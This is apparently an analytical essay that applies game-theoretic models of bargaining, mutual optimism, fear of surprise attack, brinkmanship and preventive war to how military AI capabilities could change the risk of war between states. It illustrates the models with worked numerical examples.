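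If B asks A whether its AI works, B cannot rely on the answer, because a weak A would also say yes if that got it a better offer. Fearon shows that in a model like this one, announcements alone do not change the risk of war unless the state making the demand chooses at random. A signal is more informative if it requires a sacrifice, as mobilising troops or signing an alliance does. The most convincing signals are often actions that a weak state would find too dangerous, so they can raise the risk of war.

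Fearon's best historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their chances added up to well over 100 percent, largely because Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia refused them because it believed Japan wouldn't dare to fight. Japan couldn't easily correct that belief, because Russia had no reason to trust its claims and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A state with a secret AI capability could face the same difficulty.

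A better negotiating procedure can help, but only up to a point. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, survey results on what any procedure could achieve, including one run by an impartial mediator. If the only secret is how much each state minds fighting, the mediator can propose a division in proportion to military strength, and both will accept. If military strength is secret, peace may be impossible to guarantee. Let *h* be the probability that A is strong. Some risk of war remains under every procedure if

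*a* + *b* < (1 − *h*)*D*.

A strong A demands a larger share than a weak one. If demanding the larger share carried no danger, a weak A would claim to be strong too. The larger share therefore has to come with some risk of war, which a strong A minds less than a weak one does.

With *D* = 0.2 and war costs of 0.1 for each state, a mediator can keep the peace by always giving A a share of 0.65. With *D* = 0.4 and a 25 percent chance that A is strong, no procedure can bring the probability of war below 10 percent. Mediation could still be very useful, because a single take-it-or-leave-it offer from B would produce a 25 percent chance of war. In a related model, each state's strength is partly hidden from the other. If each state's hidden strength could change the odds of victory by up to 30 percentage points, with all values equally likely, the probability of war is at least one in six.

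These figures assume that the states can sign binding treaties and that neither gains by attacking first, both of which make peace easier to reach. They also assume that a state cannot prove its strength. Baliga and Sjöström point out that inspectors could verify some things, such as whether a country has nuclear weapons. Proving how well an AI-assisted strike would work is much harder.

### Can mutual optimism cause war?

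The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this explanation mutual optimism. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) object that rational opponents should learn something from each other's willingness to fight.

They illustrate the point with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If Alice considered only her own roll, she would play with a 4, 5 or 6. Bob would do the same, so if he agrees to play he has at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore drop out with a 4, and so should he. The same argument then rules out a 5. That leaves only players with a 6, who would be paying a fee for a certain tie, so nobody plays.

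Fey and Ramsay extend this reasoning to a general theorem. If both states start from a common prior, process information rationally and know when war is about to happen, mutual optimism will not lead them to fight. The theorem also assumes that war occurs only if both states choose it, and that either can instead have a negotiated settlement on terms that don't depend on how either has behaved. Fey and Ramsay defend these last two assumptions as a way to isolate optimism from other causes of war, and they say explicitly that they exclude any gain from surprise attack.

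Slantchev and Tarar reply that such a state can impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. In one of their examples, a state expects a payoff of 1/4 from war but only 1/5 from the settlement. It wants to fight but cannot, because its opponent has chosen to negotiate. In their own model, with one offer and two types, war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic. B makes a small offer because it thinks A is probably weak, and A refuses because it knows it is strong.

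Fey and Ramsay also have an answer to this example. Once A refuses, B knows that A is strong, so it is no longer optimistic and would like to raise its offer. War happens only because the game allows B a single offer. Slantchev and Tarar respond by adding a third type. Suppose B thinks A is very strong with a probability of 30 percent, moderately strong with 33 percent and weak with 37 percent, and that A's chances of winning are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. If war costs each side 0.1, B first offers only 0.15. If A refuses, B raises its estimate that A is very strong to 48 percent. If B could make a second offer, it would offer 0.40, which a very strong A would also refuse.

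Baliga and Sjöström reach a similar conclusion with a game in which either state can start a war alone. A leader who learns that the rival also wants war becomes more pessimistic about the outcome but may still want to fight. If fighting lowers a state's payoff by 0.1 and each side's hidden strength can shift the odds of winning by up to 50 percentage points, the strongest type of state expects a payoff of 0.65 from war at first and 0.55 after learning that its rival also wants war. Both are higher than the 0.50 it would get from peace.

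Slantchev and Tarar's assumptions are more realistic for a disarming strike, which depends on surprise and which one state can launch without the other's consent. Fey and Ramsay's point about trying again still matters, because governments that can keep talking should find more deals than governments that get one offer each. But if attacking first gives a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating may lose that advantage.

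### Optimism that survives the evidence

The dice argument depends on Alice and Bob agreeing about how the dice work. If Alice thought her die was loaded in her favour and Bob thought it was fair, she would infer from Bob's willingness to play only that he didn't know about the loading. She would play if she rolled high enough, and he might too. Governments with different priors about AI could be in the same position, each treating the other's confidence as a mistake.

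Fey and Ramsay accept that their theorem can fail in this case, citing a 2004 model by Smith and Stam in which the players lack a common prior and war can result. They also prove that a game between rational players with differing priors is strategically equivalent to one in which the players share a prior but process information imperfectly. They consider the choice between these descriptions largely a matter of taste. Their theorem still holds under some of these imperfections, such as when leaders ignore unwelcome news or fail to draw inferences from a rival's silence.

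Fearon takes a stricter view of rationality, under which people with the same information should reach the same conclusion, so he treats disagreement about shared facts as a limit on rationality. But he thinks such disagreement may matter more in practice than secret information about military strength. If secret information were the main problem, leaders in a crisis should often conclude from a rival's firmness that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He doesn't know of a clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their views of how willing a rival is to fight. This pattern is some of the best evidence that the two-belief model describes real governments, though it comes from wars fought without AI, and diplomatic records may not contain everything leaders thought.

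States sometimes agree about each other's capabilities but disagree about which ones decide a war. In an example Baliga and Sjöström take from Blainey, English leaders before the First World War based their confidence on their country's financial power, while German leaders relied on superior military technology and strategy. Two governments could similarly agree that one has more computing power and the other more missiles, yet each expect to win. Baliga and Sjöström model this kind of disagreement by supposing that each side has received a private signal about which factor matters more. This fits cases where the governments would agree after comparing signals. If their priors differ, they would still disagree even after a mediator pooled their evidence.

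### Optimism about striking first

Shuman's master's thesis, *Mutual Optimism and First Strike Advantages* (2014), models both in one game. A dissatisfied state decides whether to start a crisis without knowing whether it has a first-strike advantage, though its rival knows. The two states then decide simultaneously whether to attack. In the most interesting equilibrium, the dissatisfied state attacks whether or not the advantage is real. If it is real, the rival attacks too, and each side believes that it will win. If it isn't, the dissatisfied state attacks alone and gains nothing from going first. Shuman compares this to Egypt's surprise attack on Israel in 1973, six years after an Israeli first strike had destroyed most of the Egyptian air force.

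The mathematics does not support the role that Shuman gives to belief. In this equilibrium, the dissatisfied state starts a crisis only if it would prefer war to peace even without an advantage, so it would attack even if it were certain that it had none. Peace is worth nothing to it once the crisis begins, and neither side can make an offer.

The weaker state's belief about whether it has a first-strike advantage starts to matter if that state places some value on peace. As a simple repair, suppose peace is worth 0.35 to the weaker state and its rival is unprepared. The weaker state wins with probability 0.4 without the advantage and 0.6 with it, and war reduces its payoff by 0.1. Attacking is worth 0.30 without the advantage and 0.50 with it, so the weaker state attacks if it thinks the chance of having the advantage is above one quarter. The rival could prevent this by raising the weaker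 state's share to 0.50, but a rival that knew the advantage was imaginary would see no reason to do so.

Shuman's assumption that only the rival knows the truth has some basis. A state that plans to find hidden launchers with AI knows its own sensors, but the defender knows how many decoys it has and where the launchers are. Each side therefore has some of the information needed to judge whether the search would work, and both have reasons to keep what they know secret.

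### What an application to AI has to assume

Satellites can show roughly how large a rival's data centres are, but not which algorithms run inside. Hidden differences in military strength may therefore be large, and in Baliga and Sjöström's results that makes war harder to avoid.

The bargaining models assume that each government knows its own strength, but this may not hold for military AI. A company may understand its AI systems better than the government that hopes to use them, and perhaps nobody knows how well they would work in a real disarming strike. A government in that position has little to disclose, and its confidence depends more on its prior beliefs than on secret information.

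The stakes may also change over time. If a lead in AI could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, the leading state might not keep to a settlement made today. Fearon treats expected shifts in power as a separate commitment problem, which can cause preventive war even when the states hold the same beliefs.

The bargaining model gives states a reason to compete in AI even if they never fight, because better odds in war bring better terms in peace. Suppose each state can spend 0.04 on AI that improves its chances of winning by 0.10, whoever attacks first. Either would gain by buying it alone. If both buy it, the odds and the terms stay as they were and each state has lost 0.04, but the arms race does not make a crisis more dangerous. If the AI helps only the state that attacks first, the two purchases move *p* from 0.55 to 0.65 and *q* from 0.45 to 0.35, leaving no deal that both states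 would keep.

The condition for peace does not include B's estimate of what would happen if A attacked first. Even if B thinks A's AI-assisted strike would almost certainly succeed, that belief gives B no reason to attack as long as B expects A to keep the deal. In a crisis, however, B may stop expecting A to keep it.

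## Fear of surprise attack and the choice to back down

A state that stops trusting its rival to hold back may strike even if it would much rather have peace. Schelling explained this in 1960 with a story that appears in Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he guesses what the burglar is thinking. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

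The crisis game described earlier had the same structure. Suppose now that a state loses 30 if it strikes first, 50 if it is struck first, 40 if both strike at once, and nothing if neither strikes. If the rival strikes with probability *p*, the state's expected loss is 50*p* if it waits and 30 + 10*p* if it strikes, so it does better to strike once *p* is above 0.75.

In the earlier game, AI lowered the threshold by improving a state's own strike. Fear of the rival's AI can also lower it. If the government believes that its rival could now find most of its launchers, so that being struck first would mean a loss of 90, the threshold falls to 0.375, even though the government's own weapons have not improved.

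A state loses 30 by attacking a peaceful rival. By attacking a rival that is attacking anyway, it saves 50 − 40 = 10 at first and 90 − 40 = 50 after the change. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the saving, so it falls from 30/40 to 30/80.

With either set of numbers, peace and mutual attack are again both equilibria. Predicting which one will happen requires an account of what each state expects the other to do.

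### How small doubts spread

Global games are models in which the players receive slightly different private information about the payoffs. Even tiny differences often rule out all but one of the outcomes that would otherwise be possible. Chassang and Padro i Miquel apply this method to surprise attack in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008; journal version 2010).

In one model, two groups repeatedly decide whether to attack. If both stay peaceful, they receive the benefits of peace and face the same choice in the next period. Once either attacks, the game ends in a conflict whose payoffs depend on who attacked first. Each group has a very accurate but imperfect private estimate of the current benefit of peace.

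A one-round version with the numbers above shows how fear of attack can lead states to strike. Peace is worth *x* to both states. A state that estimates *x* below −30 strikes whatever it expects from its rival, because even an unopposed first strike is better than such a peace. A state whose estimate is −29 would prefer peace if it could count on the rival. But the rival's estimate may well be a little lower, which would lead it to strike, so the state at −29 strikes too. A state at −28 then has the same worry about a rival at −29, and the same reasoning extends to higher estimates.

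The cutoff is the estimate of peace's value, *x*, at which a state is indifferent between striking and waiting. At that point, the rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the chance of an attack is one half. Striking yields an average of −35. If being struck first costs 50, waiting yields *x*/2 − 25, which puts the cutoff at −20. Peace that is actually worth 0 is safely above it. If being struck first costs 90, waiting yields only *x*/2 − 45 and the cutoff rises to +20. Peace worth 0 is then below the cutoff, so the states attack even if their estimates are almost exact.

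When the states are identical, peace survives small doubts if the threshold for striking is above one half. This means the loss from being struck first must be smaller than the combined losses from striking first and from a simultaneous strike, which total 70 in the example.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel distinguish between a predatory motive, which is the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, and a pre-emptive motive, which is the gain from attacking an aggressive one. If both groups knew all the payoffs exactly, only the predatory motive would determine whether peace was possible. When each group is privately unsure of the payoffs, both motives matter. Mutual attack is always an equilibrium in their model, so meeting their condition for a peaceful equilibrium to exist doesn't guarantee that the groups will reach it.

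In the model, both sides are unsure about the value of peace. According to the article, it makes little difference if they are unsure about the temptation to attack instead, which is closer to uncertainty about an AI-assisted strike. But the method still assumes that both sides interpret evidence in the same way and are nearly right.

The model can be extended to states that openly disagree by giving each state the costs it believes in and assuming each knows what the other believes. For two unlike states, the condition in the article is that the product of their losses from attacking a peaceful rival must exceed the product of their savings from pre-emption. This simplifies to the rule that the two thresholds must add up to more than 1.

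| Cost of being struck first, as A sees it | As B sees it | A's threshold | B's threshold | Sum | Can peace survive small doubts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | Yes |
| 90 | 50 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.125 | Yes |
| 90 | 90 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | No |
| 150 | 50 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.96 | No |

Peace holds here when only A is moderately frightened, because A knows that B is calm. It fails when both states are moderately frightened or when one is very frightened. In the last row, B sees no special danger in AI but still strikes because it expects A to strike.

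Pessimism made a settlement easier to find in the bargaining model, but pessimism about being struck first makes peace more fragile. The effects differ because states in the bargaining model can rely on each other to keep a deal that suits them both. A joint exercise that convinced both governments of the power of AI-assisted strikes could therefore help negotiators agree on terms and still make a crisis more dangerous.

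### Larger arsenals and unequal ones

The usual argument for deterrence is that more destructive weapons make war less attractive. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that this always holds when two equally armed groups know each other's payoffs exactly. It can fail when the groups have private doubts, because a build-up may hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than it hurts the attacker.

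Suppose striking first costs a state 30, a simultaneous strike costs 40 and being struck first costs 50. Both sides then arm until these costs rise to 35, 50 and 90. Every kind of war is now worse than before, but peace no longer survives small doubts, because 90 is more than 35 + 50.

The problem disappears at very high levels of destruction. If each side loses 500 however war starts, neither gains by striking first, and 500 is well below 500 + 500. The article concludes that peace is most secure when arsenals are extremely large, provided that the gain from pre-emption is then at its smallest. Nuclear weapons would thus tend to deter attack, while machine guns in a civil war could encourage it.

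AI might undermine that proviso. Suppose tracking and missile defence cut a state's loss from striking first from 500 to 100 and its loss from a simultaneous strike to 300, while being struck first still means a loss of 500. Since 500 is more than 100 + 300, two states with enormous arsenals are back in the dangerous region. Each would still lose 100 by striking first, so neither has a predatory motive. The position is unstable because, if the other side attacks, a state loses 200 less by striking at the same time than by waiting.

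Inequality can make peace easier to keep. When one side is overwhelmingly stronger, it has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side has little to gain by launching one. For example, if the three costs are 10, 15 and 20 for a strong state and 95, 98 and 100 for a weak one, the product of what the two states lose by attacking a peaceful rival is 950, and the product of what they save by pre-empting is 10. Peace survives easily in this case, but it would fail between two equal states with costs of 30, 40 and 90.

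The result holds only if the weaker side keeps enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable, and if it would be about equally badly off whether or not it fired them before they were destroyed. A state with a hundred vulnerable missiles may not meet the second condition, since firing them early could weaken the attack. An AI lead that put those missiles at risk would make the two states more unequal, but it would also give the weaker one a strong reason to fire early.

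A state has less reason to pre-empt if being attacked first would do it less harm, as Chassang and Padro i Miquel show for peacekeeping. If groups know each other's payoffs exactly, a promise to stop a war after some delay always makes peace harder to sustain, because it shortens the punishment for attacking. When each group is privately unsure of the other's payoffs, the same promise can help because it also limits the victim's losses. A command network that recovers quickly after a cyberattack might have a similar effect between nuclear powers.

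### When aggression provokes and when it deters

In Schelling's game, a state's incentive to strike increases with the chance that its rival will strike. Economists call such actions strategic complements. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver's incentive to keep going decreases with the chance that the other will keep going, and a driver who is sure that the other won't swerve is better off swerving. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. The distinction matters for policy because reassurance helps when fear causes aggression, but looking weak is dangerous when aggression comes from a lack of fear.

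Baliga and Sjöström ask which features of war produce each kind of game. In the simplest version of their model, two equally strong states each hold half of a disputed territory. Either can send troops to take more, and neither can recall them. If only one state sends troops, the other can concede or fight, but if both do, they fight. Moving first adds θ to a state's probability of winning, and war reduces each side's payoff by φ. Sending troops also reduces a state's payoff, for example through sanctions or lost goodwill, by an amount its rival cannot observe. A state that sends troops does best by claiming the most its rival would give up to avoid a war.

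In the model, each additional piece of territory is worth less than the one before, so losing land hurts a state more than gaining the same amount helps it. Challenges are then complements if the losses from war (φ) are small and the first-mover advantage (θ) is large, and substitutes otherwise. If the whole territory is worth 1 and half of it is worth *u*(½), challenges are always substitutes when φ is greater than *u*(½) − ½. When φ is smaller, they become complements once θ rises above some value.

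Suppose the value of a share of the territory is its square root, so half is worth 0.71. Challenges are substitutes whenever war costs more than 0.21. If war costs only 0.1, they become complements once moving first raises the chance of winning by about 29 percentage points. If it adds 35 points, a state gains 0.35 by challenging a rival that is also challenging and 0.29 by challenging a passive one, before subtracting its private cost. A state with a private cost of 0.32 would therefore challenge only out of fear that its rival would. If war costs 0.3, the gains are 0.20 against a challenging rival and 0.29 against a passive one, so a state with a private cost of 0.25 would challenge only if it expected its rival to stay passive.

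The article treats the Cold War as a series of games of chicken. During the Berlin crisis, Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that the city wasn't worth a war to the United States. Asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, he said no, but added that the Americans were the ones who would have to cross a frontier.

AI-assisted disarming strikes need not follow the logic of chicken, even though nuclear war is so costly. The condition for chicken applies to moves that leave the other side a choice, such as occupying land. Baliga and Sjöström note that if states feared surprise attacks that led automatically to war, a high cost of conflict and a large first-mover advantage could together produce strategic complements. In a 2017 draft of the article, they observe that nuclear weapons give little first-mover advantage when there is second-strike capability. A technology that threatened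 this capability could therefore turn chicken into Schelling's burglary.

Governments may also misjudge which game they are in. In 1914, trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, but German and British leaders believed that attackers had the advantage. Two governments that disagree about AI could make different mistakes at the same time. If B thinks AI has changed little, it may treat a crisis as a game of chicken and try to look tough. That toughness gives A a reason to strike if A thinks AI has made a surprise attack decisive.

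### Why costlier wars need not be rarer

In the same model, the risk of conflict can rise with the cost of war before it falls. As war becomes costlier, a state will concede more territory to avoid it, which gives its rival more reason to issue a challenge. If both states reason this way, both are more likely to send troops, and they collide more often. Once war is so costly that a state would give up everything to avoid it, its rival can't extract any more, and further increases in cost only make both sides more careful. With equal states, the turning point comes when φ + θ reaches one half.

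An example with the square-root values and no first-mover advantage illustrates the size of the effect. In this example, the private cost of a challenge is equally likely to take any value from −0.5 to 1, where a negative cost means that the challenger benefits in domestic politics. The model gives a 17 percent chance of war when war costs each side 0.05, 20 percent when it costs 0.5, and 13 percent when it costs 0.9.

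A defence that reduced the harm done by war could thus raise or lower the risk, depending on how great that harm was to begin with. If it was very great, a small reduction makes challenges more likely. A large enough reduction takes the states past the turning point, after which further reductions make challenges less likely. A reduction that large may also turn substitutes into complements, so that a show of strength frightens the rival into acting instead of discouraging it.

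There may be a similar trade-off between nuclear and conventional war. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) models states whose incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons depends on the other side's second-strike capability and on what each expects the other to do. It finds that conventional war is dramatically less likely when either side has such an incentive. By that logic, AI that weakened second-strike forces might make crises rarer but more dangerous. But this restraint probably requires both governments to see the danger. If B thinks its own forces and A's are as safe as ever, B has no special reason to avoid a conventional fight, and A may enter that fight already worried about its own missiles.

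### Conceding before anyone strikes

In Schelling's game, each side can only attack or keep the peace, but a government in a crisis can usually also back down. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studies games in which striking first is an advantage, yet nobody ever attacks. He identifies four general conditions that ensure that nobody attacks, and argues that strategists have focused too narrowly on first-strike advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors.

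An invented game shows how the option to concede can produce such stability. Two states take turns, and on its turn a state may strike, concede or hold firm. If a state concedes, the crisis ends, and that state loses 10 while the other gains 10. If a state strikes, it loses 30 and its victim loses 50, so the first-strike advantage is 20. But a state that can strike can also concede, and so lose only 10 instead of 30. Neither state therefore has a reason to strike, so neither has a reason to fear being struck. This remains true if the victim's loss rises from 50 to 90.

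In this game, a first-strike advantage does not lead to an attack as long as a state loses less by conceding than by striking first and conceding ends the danger, but either condition could fail.

Suppose the rival still strikes with probability *r* after a concession, through error or because it doubts that the concession is sincere. The expected loss from conceding is then 10(1 − *r*) + 50*r*, or 10 + 40*r*, which exceeds the loss from striking first if *r* is above one half. If the loss from being struck first is 90 instead of 50, the expected loss from conceding is 10 + 80*r*, and the threshold falls to one quarter. So AI that makes a disarming strike more frightening can restore the danger of a first strike, but only if the rival might still strike after a concession.

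Conceding may also be too damaging. If giving way meant losing 40 instead of 10, striking first would lead to a smaller loss even if the rival were certain to do nothing. A government might see a crisis this way if it thought conceding would give its rival a decisive strategic advantage. The rival might think it was asking for only a minor concession, and so not understand why the government was acting as if it could not back down.

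*Stability and the lack of control* (2009), a book chapter by Powell, analyzes crises among more than two nuclear superpowers. It shows that a crisis among *M* superpowers is completely stable if a first strike is justified only when a state puts the probability of attack above (*M* − 1)/*M*. This threshold is one half for two states and two thirds for three.

Such a fraction can come from a counting argument. Suppose three states might attack but only one can be first. Their probabilities of being first add up to at most 1. Each state strikes only if it thinks the chance that one of the other two will go first has reached its threshold. The sum of these chances across the three states counts each state's probability of being first twice, so it is at most 2. If every threshold is above two thirds, the thresholds add up to more than 2, so they cannot all have been reached.

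If strikes cannot coincide, and a state loses 30 by striking first and 50 by being struck, the threshold is 30/50, or 0.6. That is high enough to rule out an attack between two superpowers but not among three. If fear of AI raises the loss from being struck to 90, the threshold drops to one third, which is too low even for two. A threshold that is too low makes an attack possible but not certain, though it is still a reason for concern now that there are three nuclear peers.

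The counting argument also limits mutual fear only if all the governments use the same prior probabilities. Two governments with different priors could each think that the other was 70 percent likely to attack first. Their estimates would add up to 140 percent, and both could pass a threshold of 60 percent.

The ability to strike first may also be useful as a threat. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, Wagner (1991) models strategies meant to convince an adversary that a state might attack as a last resort. The state need not be confident that the attack would succeed. AI-assisted tracking could thus give a government bargaining power even if its generals doubted they could disarm an adversary.

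### Competing in risk

In the models described so far, war starts only when someone orders an attack. Schelling's other account of nuclear crises is brinkmanship, in which a state makes "a threat that leaves something to chance". Each side chooses how long to stay in a confrontation that could end in disaster without either side choosing it, and hopes that the other will back down first.

Which account fits a crisis depends on its circumstances. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, classify crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and by how far leaders can control escalation. Better tracking with AI might strengthen the incentive to go first, and automated systems that react to each other might weaken leaders' control.

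Powell's models only partly support the frequent description of a brinkmanship crisis as a contest that the more determined side wins. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) analyses a crisis in which each state is unsure of its adversary's resolve. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) uses a simpler model and finds that the less resolved state sometimes prevails, and that some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolved opponent.

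*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) gives a recent version with explicit payoffs. Two states move up a scale of escalation until one concedes or a disaster occurs at a level neither can predict. Disaster gives both states 0. Otherwise, the state that concedes gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus whatever winning is worth to it. Each state has a private estimate of its own benefit from winning and decides how far to escalate before conceding. It continues as long as the chance of gaining that benefit in the next moment outweighs the risk of losing the safe payoff of 1.

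Suppose each state's benefit is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, a state with benefit *x* plans to hold out until the chance of having escaped disaster has fallen to (1 − *x*)e^*x*. That chance is 82 percent for a benefit of 0.5 and 25 percent for a benefit of 0.9. The confrontation ends when the state with the smaller benefit gives in, so the overall probability of a peaceful outcome is about 87 percent, higher than either figure.

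That probability doesn't depend on how dangerous each step of escalation is. Barry Nalebuff proved a similar result in 1986, which Sorokin and Winter call the neutrality of escalation. If every step becomes twice as risky, both states stop earlier, and the total risk they run before one of them concedes doesn't change. Sorokin and Winter point out that hotlines, better early warning and tighter control over launch authority won't necessarily make peace more likely if they only reduce the risk at each step. The same reasoning implies that AI-driven accidents would not change the overall chance of disaster, as long as both governments knew how likely such accidents were.

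Governments might not know how risky each step is. If both think that each step carries half its true risk, they will go further than they should, and the chance of disaster rises from 13 percent to 21 percent in the example with benefits between 0 and 1. This calculation extends the published model and gives the same result as doubling what each state hopes to gain. Neutrality is therefore a poor reason to be relaxed about automation, since new AI systems have too short a record for anyone to estimate how likely they are to fail in a crisis.

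Neutrality also requires that a state can take risks without changing anything else. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models a dispute in which conventional forces affect both the balance of power and the risk of nuclear war. A government that used AI to improve its conventional targeting might therefore gain an advantage in the fighting and raise the nuclear risk with the same decision. Powell (2003) found a related tension in national missile defence, which would make a rogue state somewhat more likely to back down against the United States but would raise the risk of a nuclear attack unless the defence was extremely effective.

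### Knowing what winning is worth

Sorokin and Winter's main finding is that better private information on both sides raises the chance of peace. This information is about each side's own stakes, not AI capability. Each state learns more accurately what it would gain by prevailing, such as the value of a disputed strait minus the cost of holding it, but learns nothing about its rival.

Better information makes peace more likely. A state that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner, and one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer, but the first effect is larger because the crisis ends as soon as either side concedes. If the benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the probability of peace is 0.286 when neither state knows more than that, and 0.533 when each knows its own benefit exactly. For benefits between 0 and 1, the probability rises from 0.80 to 0.87.

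Higher stakes have the opposite effect. If large benefits become more common and the average benefit rises from one half to two thirds, the probability of peace drops from 0.87 to 0.81. Both states are worse off on average, even though winning is worth more. If governments come to believe that the winner of a dispute will also lead in AI, the model predicts that they will tolerate more risk.

The information result rests on the assumption that the two states' benefits are independent, so nothing A learns about its own stakes has any bearing on B's. But how well A's tracking system works affects what both states can expect from a war. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about such cases, so their result doesn't support the conclusion that both governments should test their AI systems more thoroughly. In Schelling's game, a successful test could increase the loss that the other side expects from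 waiting, the same change that lowered the threshold from 0.75 to 0.375.

Even when the information is about stakes, improving only one side's information raises the chance of peace less reliably than improving both sides'. If the two states start out equally well informed, a small improvement on one side raises the chance of peace by half as much as the same improvement on both. If one state starts out better informed than the other, a one-sided improvement can lower the chance of peace.

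In the article's example, B knows its own benefit exactly, while A knows little more than that its benefit is around 0.5. A then gives way so quickly in most cases that the probability of peace is 99.999 percent. If A learns slightly more about its stakes, it sometimes has reason to hold out, and the chance of disaster rises. Nobody has proved whether a large improvement on one side, starting from equality, could leave peace less likely than no improvement at all. Sorokin and Winter have not found such a case in numerical searches.

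## Preventive attack on an AI programme that cannot be seen clearly

A state may also attack outside a crisis because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a large, fast shift in power can cause such a war even when neither state has any secrets. The rising state would like to promise restraint, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is strong.

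Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two years. B is developing military AI that will be ready in the second year unless A attacks in the first. B could get 0.2 by fighting in the first year, or 0.8 by fighting with the AI in the second. War in the first year would also destroy 0.2 of that year's prize, leaving A with 0.6. In peacetime, A gives B whatever B could get by fighting, so A keeps 0.8 in the first year and 0.2 in the second, or 1.0 in total. If A attacks, it gets 0.6 in the first year and stops the AI, so it keeps 0.8 in the second, or 1.4 in total.

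Let *w*₀ be what B can get by fighting today, *w*₁ what it can get with the AI, and *c* the value that war destroys. A's total is (1 − *w*₀) + (1 − *w*₁) in peace and (1 − *w*₀ − *c*) + (1 − *w*₀) in war, so A attacks if

*w*₁ − *w*₀ > *c*.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, use the same condition but give the second year less weight.

Both states would prefer to war a deal in which B took 0.2 this year and 0.3 next year. A would get 1.5 instead of 1.4, and B would get 0.5 instead of 0.4. But B could get 0.8 next year by threatening to fight, so A has no reason to believe that B would settle for 0.3.

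B might try to make concessions before it becomes strong, which Debs and Monteiro's game does not allow. Even if B gave up its whole share this year, A would get only 1.2 from peace. When early concessions are possible, A attacks only if the shift exceeds *c* + *w*₀, which is 0.4 here. If the AI raised B's prospects only to 0.5, B could secure peace by giving up 0.1 this year. Speed matters because B can concede only what it holds before it becomes strong, and a slower rise gives it more years to make concessions.

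### How sure a state must be before it strikes

A may not know whether the shift is coming. Suppose A would lose 100 if B won an AI race, and would lose 20 by striking, which always works. If B has a programme, it succeeds with probability 0.5. If A thinks the programme exists with probability *q*, its expected loss from doing nothing is 50*q*, so A is better off striking when *q* is above 0.4.

If nuclear retaliation raises the loss from a strike to 100, striking is never the better choice, because doing nothing leads to a loss of at most 50. Even a 37.5 percent chance of retaliation raises the expected loss from striking to 50.

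The threshold depends on three other beliefs, as these invented cases show.

| Loss if B wins the race | Chance that a programme succeeds | Cost of a strike | Striking pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 20 | never |
| 100 | 0.5 | 100 | never |
| 300 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.67 |

The last row describes a government that thinks losing the race would be three times as bad as suffering retaliation. In this model, nuclear deterrence stops a preventive attack only if the attacker doesn't think losing the race would be worse than retaliation.

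Two governments' estimates can also put them in different rows. If B's engineers give their programme a 10 percent chance of success, B will see no reason for A to attack and may leave its data centres unprotected. A, which puts the chance at 90 percent, could already be past its threshold for attacking. Sharing B's test results may not correct A's estimate if the two governments have different priors.

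### Attacks on programmes that do not exist

The model so far takes A's belief *q* as given. Debs and Monteiro let B choose secretly whether to arm, so *q* depends on what B has to gain from arming. If B arms, A may or may not find conclusive evidence before deciding whether to attack. B's investment improves its odds in war only after a delay, which gives A time to strike. David Lake, replying on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, identifies this delay as the key innovation.

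If A can always see what B is doing, B doesn't arm, because it knows that A would attack. When B has a good chance of escaping detection, it can't always arm, because A would then always attack, even without evidence. But if B never armed, A would have no reason to attack without evidence, and B could gain from arming secretly. In equilibrium, B therefore arms some of the time and A attacks without evidence some of the time, and neither can predict what the other will do.

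Debs and Monteiro's updated appendix (2016) gives formulas for this equilibrium. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which the AI shifts power by 0.6 and war destroys 0.2, and also sets B's cost of arming at 0.1.

| Chance that A detects a programme | B arms | A attacks without evidence | Chance of war | Share of wars in which B has no programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 83% | 83% | 67% |
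| 50% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 44% |
| 70% | 63% | 44% | 69% | 24% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the second row, A finds nothing and still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that B is arming. At that probability, attacking and waiting are worth the same to A. A can therefore attack a B that has no programme without misreading the evidence. B would be safer if it could prove that it wasn't arming, but it has no way to do so in this game.

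Better detection reduces the risk of war only gradually until the chance of detection reaches five in six, at which point B stops arming and the risk of war falls to zero. Below that level, B arms more often as detection improves, because A is more reassured when it finds nothing and so attacks less readily without evidence.

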